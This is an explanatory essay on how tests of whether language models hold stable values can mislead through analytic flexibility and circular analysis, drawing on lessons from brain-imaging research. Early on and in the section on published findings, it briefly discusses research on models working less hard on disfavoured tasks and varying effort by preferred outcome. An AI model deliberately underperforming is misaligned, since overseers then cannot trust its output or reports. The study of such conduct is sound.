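# Analytic flexibility and circular analysis in tests of whether AI models have stable values

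## What it means to say that a model has stable values, and how this is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a vast quantity of text to produce written replies to instructions, called prompts. When a prompt poses a moral dilemma, the reply usually favors one value over another, such as honesty over kindness or privacy over safety. Researchers collect thousands of these replies to measure value consistency, the degree to which a model's choices or statements express the same value priorities across repetitions, wordings, tasks and contexts.

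Two faults can arise between collecting a model's replies and publishing a score. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible ways of collecting, coding and analysing data. It misleads readers when they see one result and never learn of the others. Circular analysis means using the same data to select or define something and then to test it, when the test result depends on the selection. Either fault can make noise look like consistency, and flexibility can also hide real consistency.

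Researchers measure value consistency mainly to predict how a model will behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may meet in use. If a model's priorities held steady, a few hundred answers could indicate what it would do in situations nobody has tested. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) hope that measuring values can provide an "early warning system" for risky behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) add that a model might work less hard on tasks it disfavours, and that preferences may bear on whether AI systems have welfare.

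Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, treat consistency as a necessary condition for having a value at all, so it must be established before any claim about which values a model has. But a high consistency score is not always desirable. Moore told Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) that on contested questions people may prefer a model that presents a range of views.

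### Four claims under one name

"This model has stable values" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What the researcher changes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repetition | Nothing: same prompt, same settings, new conversation | Many runs of each question |
| Same answer under rewording | The words, the order of the options or the language, with the meaning kept | Several versions of each question |
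| Same priorities across scenarios | The situation or the task | A separate ranking of values for each setting |
| Stated priorities match conduct | The kind of output, from professing to doing | A ranking the model states, set against what it does |

Passing one test of stable values does not guarantee passing another. A program that always prints "A" gives perfectly consistent answers but has no values. A model that picks honesty over privacy in seven out of ten runs, in every setting, has stable priorities even though its answers vary from run to run.

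The last claim depends on a distinction from economics between stated and revealed preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses "stated preferences" for the values a model endorses in the abstract and "revealed preferences" for those that researchers infer from its choices in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues are stricter and count a preference as revealed only if the choice has consequences for the model, because picking an option in a story is not yet behavior.

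### From answers to a score: an invented case

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model ranks honesty, privacy, care and obedience to instructions. She writes 60 dilemmas set in hospitals, ten for each of the six pairs of values, and another 60 set in schools. In one dilemma, a daughter asks whether her father has stopped taking his medicine, and the model can tell her or decline.

The pipeline is the whole chain from prompts to final score. It starts with elicitation, which is how the researcher gets answers from the model. She uses forced choice, where the model must pick one of two options and can't give a neutral answer. She could have allowed "it depends", let the model reason at length first, or asked each question twenty times instead of once.

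Next, she codes the answers, which means assigning a value label to each one. She counts declining to tell the daughter as a win for privacy, but another coder could count it as obedience, because the hospital has also told the model not to discuss patients. In the selection step, she decides whether to keep or drop replies that refuse both options and answers that change between runs. In the grouping step, she sorts finer labels into her four values, and whether she puts "protecting the vulnerable" under care changes how often care wins.

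She then builds a value profile, a list with one number for each value. Hers shows what share of its 30 dilemmas each value won.

| Setting | Honesty | Privacy | Care | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Schools | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The last step, scoring, reduces the two rows to one number for how well they agree. Even two defensible options at each of the six steps give her 2⁶ = 64 possible pipelines.

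Real pipelines follow the same steps. Chiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write more than 10,000 dilemmas and drew 3,000 at random. The same model labelled the values behind each action and sorted them into 16 classes. The researchers then converted wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. As a check, two people rated how well the labels supported the actions in 150 dilemmas, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5. This is good evidence that the labels fit, but other labels might have fitted equally well and produced a different ranking.

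### What the scores mean

**Percent agreement** is the share of questions that get the same answer twice. If the model answers the 60 hospital dilemmas again and gives the same answer to 54, it scores 0.90. A model choosing at random between two options would score 0.50 on average. Chance agreement can be much higher if the model favors one position. A model that picks the first option 90% of the time, regardless of its content, would score 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on average. Some researchers therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level.

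**Rank correlation** compares two orderings. The most common version, Spearman's ρ, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places each item moves and n is the number of items. Between hospitals and schools, all four values move one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.60. Identical orders give 1.0, reversed orders −1, and random orders 0 on average. With only four values, 5 of the 24 possible orders score 0.60 or better, so a random order would do so about 21% of the time.

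**Cosine similarity** treats each profile as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. It multiplies the profiles entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. Here the score is 1.08/1.10 = 0.98. A score of 1.0 means the two profiles have the same proportions. But a model that chose by coin flip would score about 0.97 in this design, because all its win shares would be near 0.5 and its arrows would therefore point in nearly the same direction. If the researcher first subtracts 0.5 from every entry, the coin-flipping model scores 0 on average and her model scores 0.80.

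**Held-out prediction accuracy** is the share of withheld choices that a ranking predicts correctly after being fitted to the model's other choices. A researcher might fit a ranking to 45 dilemmas and correctly predict 12 of the other 15, for a score of 0.80. If the model chose randomly between two options, the score would average 0.50, and the ranking would predict at least 12 of the 15 correctly about twice in a hundred tries. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) relies on this kind of score when fitting a single scale of utilities to a model's choices.

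How well a held-out score reflects prediction in untested situations depends on what the researcher held out. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a statistical model predicted unseen actions well when it had been trained on actions of the same kind. Its concordance index, the share of pairs it put in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable AI models. The paper then sets a harder test, in which the statistical model is trained on two subject domains and predicts the third. Stable values are worth finding because they would help predict behavior in new kinds of situations, and only the harder test resembles that task.

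### What published tests have found

Models differ widely in how consistently they respond when a test is repeated. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models sort statements ten times by how far they agreed with them. Two Qwen3 models produced identical sorts every time, a correlation of 1.000. The correlation for GPT-5.1 was 0.473, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. This supports the warning in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) that repeat testing is still necessary at temperature 0.

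*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the queries on a subjective task, predicting emoji, got differing answers across five runs at the low temperature of 0.2. Predicting emoji is quite different from expressing moral priorities. The criterion was also strict, since one different answer in five runs was enough to count. A model that gave its most common answer 87% of the time would give it in all five runs only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

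To test the effect of rewording, Moore and colleagues asked several large models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, with paraphrases, translations and open-ended versions. The models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 165 people, but they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones.

**Priorities across scenarios.** In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of rewording a question and changing the task separately. They asked models to choose between countries on traits such as "better vibes", either with no task attached or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, paraphrasing produced significant shifts in 10% of comparisons and changing the task did so in 37%, so a robustness check that only reworded the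 question would have missed most of the shifts.

They also had models rank 50 outcomes, from small sums of money to nuclear war. The rank correlation between tasks averaged 0.96, yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. Both can be true because nuclear war ranks far below a gift of money in every task, and wide gaps like this keep the correlation high even when the order of closely ranked outcomes, such as one human life versus another, changes between tasks.

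It is less clear whether the values themselves changed. A model drafting a Reddit post may be predicting what its user wants to say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from a change in the model's preferences. The cause matters little for predicting behavior, since the choices changed either way.

Chiu and colleagues got a more favourable result by comparing value rankings across five settings, such as healthcare and education. Krippendorff's alpha for these revealed preferences was 0.762 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.692 for GPT-4o. It was lower for stated preferences, at 0.550 and 0.629, and they concluded that revealed preferences are more consistent. But they measured stated preferences across five question wordings and revealed preferences across five settings, so the comparison mixes two of the four claims.

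The evidence for stable values is weakest when models' stated priorities are compared with their conduct. In the same study, the rank correlation between stated and revealed priorities was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth of sixteen when asked, but first when making choices. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (+0.35) than its own answers did (+0.24). *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences from dedicated elicitation tasks did not consistently account for how models acted in strategic games.

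Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, show that a ranking can predict a model's choices between outcomes without predicting how well it works for them. They fitted rankings to seven models' choices, and the rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944. Then they told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, which shows that the judges could detect effort and counts against the objection that the models were already doing their best. Whether the rankings would predict some other kind of conduct remains open.

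Wang and colleagues tested conduct directly by having 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models showed preferences, for instance choosing the shorter version more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative. However, these preferences are about work and provide little evidence about honesty or privacy.

Poor repeatability also limits what any of these comparisons can show. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calculates that if a measure correlates only 0.40 with itself on retesting, its correlation with even a perfectly measured behaviour cannot exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. A weak correlation between measured values and behaviour may therefore reflect a noisy questionnaire.

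### Two different faults

The hypothetical researcher has three scores, 0.98, 0.80 and 0.60, for the same pair of profiles. If she publishes only the first, she has exploited analytic flexibility. Nothing in the calculation of the 0.98 guaranteed a high score for her model in particular, and a reader who saw all three scores could judge them.

Her result can be biased even if she computed only one of the three. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish running many tests and reporting the best from running a single test that would have been different had the data been different. Suppose she notices that honesty and privacy have swapped places, decides that ranks are too crude for values so close together, and computes only the cosine. If the order had held, she would have reported the rank correlation. Her reasoning is respectable and she has hidden nothing, but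 her way of choosing the statistic still favoured a high score. Gelman and Loken came to regret the word "fishing" because it suggests a deliberate search, which lets honest researchers assume they don't have the problem. Gelman (2018) stresses in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* that such choices include how the data are processed, so labelling and exclusion matter as much as the final statistic.

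Circular analysis can occur even when a researcher plans a single analysis in advance and follows the plan. Suppose she decides before collecting data to drop every dilemma on which the model's two runs disagree, because she assumes those dilemmas are ambiguous. She then reports how often the two runs agree on the remaining dilemmas. Her model scores 54 out of 54, but any model would get a perfect score because she has removed every disagreement. If a model answered by coin flip, she would keep about 30 of 60 dilemmas and still report agreement of 1.00. A third run would expose the problem, because the coin-flipping model's agreement on the dilemmas she kept would fall to about 0.50.

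Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call circular analysis "double dipping", a name that became common after researchers found the error in brain imaging. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, list circularity and flexibility as separate mistakes. For circular analysis, they recommend selecting on one part of the data and testing on another, or running the analysis on simulated noise. For flexibility, they recommend preregistration (recording the plan before seeing the data), standard methods and replication. Flexibility is harder for outsiders to detect because researchers rarely disclose every analysis they might have done.

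Using data twice is not always circular. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that the blanket rule against it is wrong, and that validity depends on how the selection and the test are related. Trhlik and colleagues, for example, kept only the roughly 80% of decisions in which swapping the order of the options did not change the winner. That filter removes noise within each task but does not force the tasks to agree with one another, which is what they were testing.

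Splitting the data does not always remove circularity. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) selected its questionnaire items on one half of the runs and recomputed their reliability on the other half. The coefficients barely changed, from .930–.974 to .931–.972. But separate runs of the same models correlated at .965 or higher, so the second half was nearly a copy of the first and was very unlikely to give a different result. The paper limits the stability figure to repeated samples from those 25 models, which leaves open whether the questionnaire's structure would hold for other models.

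## Circular analysis: what brain imaging learned

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain while a person performs a task. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often around 100,000 of them. That is too many to examine one by one, so researchers usually choose a region of interest, a set of voxels that seems to respond to the task, and study it closely. Researchers who put thousands of dilemmas to a language model and then concentrate on the ones with clear answers make the same kind of choice. Neuroscientists have debated at length when that choice is safe, and their simulations and surveys apply directly to tests of a model's values.

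### When selection distorts a result

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* allows a researcher to select and test on the same data if the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect does not exist. To apply the rule, she can imagine data with no effect and ask whether her selection would make a positive result more likely. If it would, her estimates will be distorted and her significance test invalid.

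Defining a region by anatomy is not circular, because the location of the amygdala doesn't depend on how active it was during the experiment. But if a researcher selects the voxels that responded more to faces than to houses, and then uses the same scans to test whether that region responds more to faces, she would get a positive result even from random data.

Selecting voxels by their measured response favors those that noise has pushed upward, because each measurement is the sum of a true effect and noise, and the researcher can only apply her threshold to the sum. Suppose every voxel in a region has a true response of 1.0, and noise adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability. If she keeps the voxels that measure above 1.2, she keeps about half of them, all measuring 1.5. On a second scan, the same voxels would average 1.0. She was right that the region is active, but she overstated its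 response by half.

Selection includes dropping data, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues also count weighting, which gives some measurements more influence than others, and sorting, which divides them into groups. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe researchers who find no overall change in a set of neurons after a manipulation, then split the neurons by their earlier activity and find that the groups changed differently. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because neurons that measured low by chance the first time will tend to measure higher the second time.

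The distortion usually favours the researcher's hypothesis, because people select for what they hope to find. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results", and they suspect that authors, reviewers and editors find such results more attractive.

### Two demonstrations

For their first demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In some trials participants judged whether the object was animate, and in others whether it was pleasant. They asked whether activity patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, would reveal the object's category and which judgement the person was making.

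The researchers first used all the scanning runs to select every voxel whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then computed a typical pattern for each condition from the odd-numbered runs, and classified each pattern from the even-numbered runs by which of two typical patterns it resembled more. This procedure was right more than 90% of the time for both the object's category and the judgement, compared with 50% for guessing.

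They then ran the same procedure on random numbers and got equivalent accuracy. The random numbers served as a null model, an artificial dataset known to lack the property under test. The researchers had split the data into odd and even runs too late, after using the even runs to choose the voxels. Some voxels had differed between conditions in the same direction in both halves by chance, and the researchers had selected those voxels.

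When the researchers chose the voxels with independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object's category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had given accuracies above 90% for both, although only the category effect remained significant with independent data.

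The second demonstration is subtler, because the selection and the test used different comparisons. The researchers simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels containing a block of 100 that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a strict correction for the number of tests, and found roughly the right block. They then tested whether this region responded more to A than to B, although the true difference was zero. In 100 simulations, they got 20 false positives at the 0.05 level and 9 at the 0.01 level, whereas a valid test should give about 5 and 1.

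Condition A appeared in both comparisons. A voxel near the threshold was more likely to be selected if noise had raised its response to A, while noise in its response to B did not affect selection. A test of values can have the same flaw. If a researcher picks themes on which a model favoured honesty over obedience in hospital dilemmas, and then compares hospitals with schools on those themes, the model will tend to look more honest in hospitals even if it behaves identically in both settings.

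To find out how common the error was, Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that these papers' main claims were wrong. A paper counted if it had at least one circular analysis, even if its main claim did not depend on it, and the survey could not measure how large the distortions were.

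### The dispute over brain and personality

An earlier episode is especially similar to a test of stable values. According to *Voodoo and circularity errors* (Vul and Pashler, 2012), a research group reported in 2006 that individual voxels in face-selective parts of the brain had stable preferences for particular stimuli. Baker, Hutchison and Kanwisher then applied the same analysis to voxels from the nasal cavity, which contains no brain tissue, and found a similar variety of stable preferences.

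Vul and Pashler were already puzzled by some very high correlations between brain activity and personality, and the nasal-cavity result suggested to them that circular analysis might be the cause. One study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and distress at social rejection, and another had reported 0.96 between activity in a different region and proneness to anxiety. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that correlations this high were implausible. As with noisy value questionnaires, unreliable measures limit the expected correlation, in this case to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (each measure's correlation with itself on retesting). Personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and Vul and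 colleagues judged that fMRI measures rarely exceed 0.7. Even a perfect relationship should therefore produce a correlation of about √(0.8 × 0.7), which they gave as 0.74.

They collected 55 articles containing 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers how they had computed the correlations. They received replies for 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had chosen voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data.

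Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with 10 imaginary people, 10,000 voxels of pure noise and a random personality score. The average of the voxels that passed a threshold of p < 0.01 correlated with the score at around 0.8, and the scatterplot looked convincing. They also searched 3,315 New York stocks over ten trading days and found a set that temperatures on an Alaskan island "predicted" with a correlation of −0.87.

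The critics accepted that the correlations were inflated but disagreed about how much this mattered. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that the studies had performed one valid test, a search of the whole brain for reliable correlations, and that the reported values merely described what the search had found. In their simulation, samples of typical size rarely yielded large correlations from noise alone, and they estimated the average inflation at a modest 0.12. Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.*, thought the original argument was overstated and cast unfair suspicion on sound methods.

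Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in their *Reply to comments*, answered that researchers had plainly treated the values as measurements. They quoted a 2005 paper that credited brain activity with explaining 74% of the variation in how well people sense their own bodily signals, compared with 16% for a personality questionnaire. They agreed that a sample of 18, the average in their survey, would rarely produce a correlation of 0.8 from noise, but the studies that had reported correlations of 0.8 averaged only 12 people. They also conceded that they had been careless in calling any particular correlation impossible, because 0.74 is a limit on the expected average, which a single sample can exceed. Even so, 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from circular analyses.

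The estimate of 0.12 is weak evidence, because it compares the averages of two groups of studies that measured different things. A better check is to reanalyse the same data without the circular step. Vul and colleagues knew of just one such reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so it fell from 66% to 31%. One case can't establish the typical inflation, but it shows that the inflation can be substantial.

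Lindquist and Gelman argue in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging* that a search with a proper correction for multiple tests can validly show that some correlation exists, but that the value reported afterwards will be "radically inflated". This distinction matters for language models because few people doubt that a model's moral choices are more regular than coin flips, and a valid test that confirms this tells them little. They want to know how regular the choices are, and circular selection distorts that number. Vul and Pashler add that stricter thresholds make the inflation worse in brain imaging. Fewer voxels with no signal pass a stricter threshold, but noise has raised the correlations of those that do by a larger amount.

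Studies can inflate correlations even without reusing data. In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) considered a study with 20 participants that defines ten regions in advance, so there is no circular selection. Suppose the true correlation in each region is 0.4. With a threshold of p < 0.005, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to count as significant, which happens only 13% of the time. The significant correlations average 0.69. Yarkoni concluded that small samples and strict thresholds were the main causes of the inflation.

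Vul and colleagues replied that the two explanations work together. When researchers publish only their significant results, the published effects are too large. A circular analysis does the same filtering within a single study, across thousands of voxels. A researcher studying AI values could make the error Yarkoni described without reusing data. If she tests sixteen values with a few dilemmas each and reports only the statistically significant preferences, she will overstate their strength.

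By 2012, Vul and Pashler had the impression that circular correlations had become rare in new papers. But they knew of only one reanalysis of old results, even though most of the raw data existed. They said there were so few because researchers gain little by correcting their own published findings.

### Selecting on the data without bias

Researchers could avoid the problem by fixing every selection in advance, but a selection fixed in advance can miss the effect they are looking for. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, give an example from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. The same team ran two very similar experiments, and one brain response peaked about 200 milliseconds later in the second. A time window based on the first experiment would have missed the later peak.

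They propose instead using the data to choose the window, through a comparison that carries no information about the effect under test. To compare two conditions, the researcher averages all the trials from both, finds the peak of the combined average, and tests for a difference between the conditions there. If there is no true difference, a chance difference is no more likely at the peak than anywhere else.

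The combined average must give every trial equal weight. Suppose the two conditions have N₁ and N₂ independent trials with noise variance σ², and their averages receive weights w₁ and w₂ in the combined average. The covariance between the combined average and the difference between conditions (first minus second) is σ²(w₁/N₁ − w₂/N₂). With 20 trials in the first condition and 80 in the second, averaging the two condition averages gives each a weight of 0.5. The covariance is σ²(0.025 − 0.00625), which is positive, so the researcher will tend to pick moments when noise has raised the average of the condition with fewer trials. If every trial counts equally, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the covariance is σ²(0.01 − 0.01) = 0.

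Bowman and colleagues call this equal weighting the fully flattened average. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had warned that such selection can be biased when conditions have unequal numbers of trials. Bowman and colleagues prove that the flattened average avoids this bias under reasonable assumptions, and their simulations suggest that it also copes with noise that is correlated over time. The researcher still has to commit to the method before seeing the results.

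Whether a filter is safe depends on what the researcher tests afterwards. Suppose she asks a model each of 1,000 dilemmas ten times, five times in each of two wordings, and keeps the dilemmas on which at least eight of the ten answers match. If she then tests whether the second wording pushes the model towards honesty, the filter doesn't bias the result, because chance shifts towards and away from honesty remain equally likely. If she tests whether the two wordings give the same answers, the filter is circular, because it selected dilemmas for matching answers. Even if the model chose between two answers by coin flip, about 109 dilemmas would pass the filter, and on those an answer to one wording would match an answer to the other 68% of the time instead of 50%.

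### Old knowledge in a new finding

New data can't fix every kind of circularity. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) distinguishes circular analysis of noise, which produces findings that fail to replicate, from circular analysis of knowledge, which produces findings that replicate but add nothing new. In the second kind, a researcher tests a new idea against a null model so weak that almost any idea would beat it.

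Rubinov's example is an invented property called "cosmicity", the resemblance of a complex system to the universe. Brains and galaxies both form networks of billions of interacting elements, so a brain will score higher on cosmicity than a random network does. The higher score probably follows from accepted facts about brain structure, so a researcher should not conclude from it alone that cosmicity matters to how brains work. She should first build a benchmark model, an artificial dataset that reproduces the accepted facts and is otherwise random, and check whether real brains score higher than the model. Rubinov estimates that the problem affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over about a decade. This estimate depends on his judgement of what the field already knew, so it is less certain than a count of papers that reused their data.

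The same question applies to the average rank correlation of 0.96 that Trhlik and colleagues found between tasks. Wide gaps between outcomes helped keep it high. To see how much such gaps can contribute, suppose a model always sorts the 50 outcomes into the same five levels of severity, with ten in each, but orders the ten at random every time. The variance of the ranks 1 to 50 is 208.25, and differences between the levels account for 200 of it. Two such rankings would have an average correlation of 200/208.25, which is also 0.96.

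The correlation alone can't rule out that the models ordered similar outcomes at random, though they may not have. The changes in rank that Trhlik and colleagues reported for individual outcomes are more informative. Someone could fairly object that preferring a gift of money to a nuclear war is itself a stable value. The right benchmark depends on the claim. A correlation of 0.96 is good evidence that a model tells disasters from benefits in every task. To support the claim that it makes steady trade-offs between outcomes of similar importance, the correlation has to beat the five-level benchmark.

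### The same error in a test of values

Psychologists knew about circular selection long before brain imaging existed. Vul and colleagues trace it to Cureton, who in 1950 studied tests built by choosing, from a large pool, the questions that best predicted an outcome such as graduating from college. Cureton used random outcomes, chose the questions that best predicted them, and measured the test's validity on the same data. The validity was high even though the outcomes were random, and he called all such figures "Baloney!" A researcher who builds a value test from the dilemmas that a model answers most consistently is doing much the same thing.

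Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option dilemmas at random in three separate runs. The chance that all three answers to a dilemma match is 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. A researcher who drops every dilemma with differing answers, as in the hospital example, will keep about 250. The three runs will agree on all of those, and a fourth run will match them on about half.

Real models don't answer entirely at random, so the table adds two imaginary models to show what the filter does when answers are partly consistent. The first has a fixed answer to 200 dilemmas and chooses at random on the other 800. The second has a preferred option in every dilemma and picks it 70% of the time.

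| Model | Dilemmas kept | Agreement on the three runs used to select | Match with a fourth run | Agreement between two runs on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips throughout | 250 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed on 200, coin flips on 800 | 400 | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| 70% lean on every dilemma | 370 | 100% | 67% | 58% |

The filtered score is 100% for all three models, so it can't distinguish them. The fourth run can, but its scores apply only to the dilemmas that passed the filter. For the model with 200 fixed answers, 75% is accurate for those dilemmas but too high for the whole set. A researcher who publishes the 75% should also report how many dilemmas she dropped.

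A stricter filter helps with some models but not others. If the researcher requires ten identical answers instead of three, only about 2 of the 800 coin-flip dilemmas pass, and nearly everything she keeps has a fixed answer. With the model that leans 70% one way, about 28 of the 1,000 dilemmas pass. Their answers again agree 100% across the ten runs, but an eleventh run would match only about 70% of the time.

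Selection can also create false differences between models. Suppose two models answer by coin flip, and a researcher chooses dilemmas on which the first gave three identical answers. She will find 100% agreement for the first model and about 50% for the second, and may conclude that only the first has stable values. Vul and colleagues found this pattern in a brain imaging study of jealousy. Activity in one region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In another region, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.88. The jealousy researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women.

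Voxels and dilemmas are alike in the most important respect: a researcher takes many noisy measurements, selects a subset that shows the pattern she is looking for, and then measures the pattern in that subset. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that researchers often require the voxels in a region to be next to one another, which limits how closely the selection can follow the noise. A researcher can pick any combination of dilemmas, so her selection can follow the noise more closely. However, she has perhaps a thousand dilemmas to choose from, compared with 100,000 voxels, which leaves less room for extreme results by chance.

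The biggest difference between brain imaging and tests of AI models is how hard it is to collect new data. According to The Transmitter's *Power shortages dim results of many neuroimaging studies*, the median imaging study has about 23 participants, while reproducible links between brain scans and behaviour require thousands. Scanning that many people is slow and expensive, so a neuroscientist may have to divide up a small dataset. A fourth run of 250 dilemmas takes only 250 short replies from a model. Outsiders can also collect new replies if the original researchers publish their prompts and the list of dilemmas they kept, and if the model is still available. Corrections therefore don't depend on researchers revisiting their own findings, which Vul and Pashler found they seldom did.

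Repeating the same prompts is a limited check, though. Vul and colleagues at first recommended choosing voxels on some scanning runs and testing them on other runs from the same people. In their reply, they accepted that a stricter test might be necessary, with one group of people for selection and another for testing, because new scans of the same people don't show how far a result depends on who took part. Running the same dilemmas a fourth time on a language model is like scanning the same people again. It exposes selection that has picked up random variation between runs, but not selection that has favoured a particular wording or setting. If a model gives identical answers every time, as the two Qwen3 models did when sorting statements, a fourth run will match the first three whatever the researcher selected. The researcher needs new wordings or new dilemmas, which take more work than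 resending a prompt.

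## Response options and coding: how answers become values

Before a researcher can select dilemmas or compare settings, she has to decide which answers the model may give and which value each answer counts towards. Either decision can change the model's apparent values even if the model stays the same.

### Which answers the model may give

GPT-4o appears to value lives in some countries above lives in others, or to value them all equally, depending on whether the question has a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had used forced choices to argue that the model ranked lives by nationality. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) then tested the effect of a neutral option by asking GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries three times in each order, for 330 answers per format. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over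 others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

GPT-4o's 330 identical answers on the five-point scale could mean that it values lives equally, or that it picks the midpoint whenever a question looks sensitive. Khan and colleagues favored the first explanation and attributed the ranking to the format. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding questions with an obvious answer, such as one life in one country against a thousand in another. If the model still chose "No preference", its neutral answers would be weak evidence of how it values lives.

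The two studies also scored answers differently. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each country, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility curves and calculated exchange rates between lives. Khan and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show what those exchange rates would have been with a neutral option. Their comparison of the two scales is sound because they scored both the same way, but it comes from one model.

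Neutral answers also cause problems for consistency scores. The 330 five-point answers have a percent agreement of 100%, but a rank correlation can't be calculated because every country ties, and Krippendorff's alpha is undefined because the answers don't vary.

Smaller changes in format also affect answers. Khan and colleagues had five models judge 600 pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales significantly shifted the ratings on five of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons first significantly shifted ratings on three, as did asking the model to play a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager. Ratings on power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, changed only with the length of the scale.

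### What happens to neutral answers

*Mind the Gap* measures how far the treatment of neutral answers can change a consistency score. The researchers tested 24 models on the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from Chiu and colleagues. To measure stated preferences, they asked the models which of two values should take priority, using five wordings for each pair. To measure revealed preferences, they recorded which action the model chose in each dilemma. They ran each part either as a forced choice or with two extra options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". They discarded the neutral answers, ranked the values from the rest, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings.

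They also asked whether more capable models had higher correlations, using the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Match between the two rankings | Correlation of that match with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
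| Neutral answers allowed, then dropped | Forced choice | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Neutral answers allowed, then dropped | Neutral answers allowed, then dropped | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

Taken alone, the middle row suggests that more capable models match their stated values better. That row has the smallest of the three p-values, and a standard correction for three tests raises it from 0.02 to 0.06. The Pearson correlation for the same data is 0.42 (p = 0.11). Readers can see how fragile the finding is because the researchers published all three protocols.

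The researchers say they dropped neutral answers because "Depends" may be a valid response to a hard moral question, but it doesn't put one value above another. Keeping such answers would create so many ties that the rankings would be useless. They also cite standard practice in surveys of people. They attribute the jump from 0.2 to 0.7 to filtering out weak preferences.

This filter uses only the stated answers, so it is not circular in the way that some brain imaging analyses were. If a model's stated and revealed rankings were unrelated, dropping its neutral answers would not raise the correlation between them on average. Two random orderings of 16 values would have a correlation of 0.7 or higher less than once in 500 tries, so the remaining stated answers do carry information about the model's choices.

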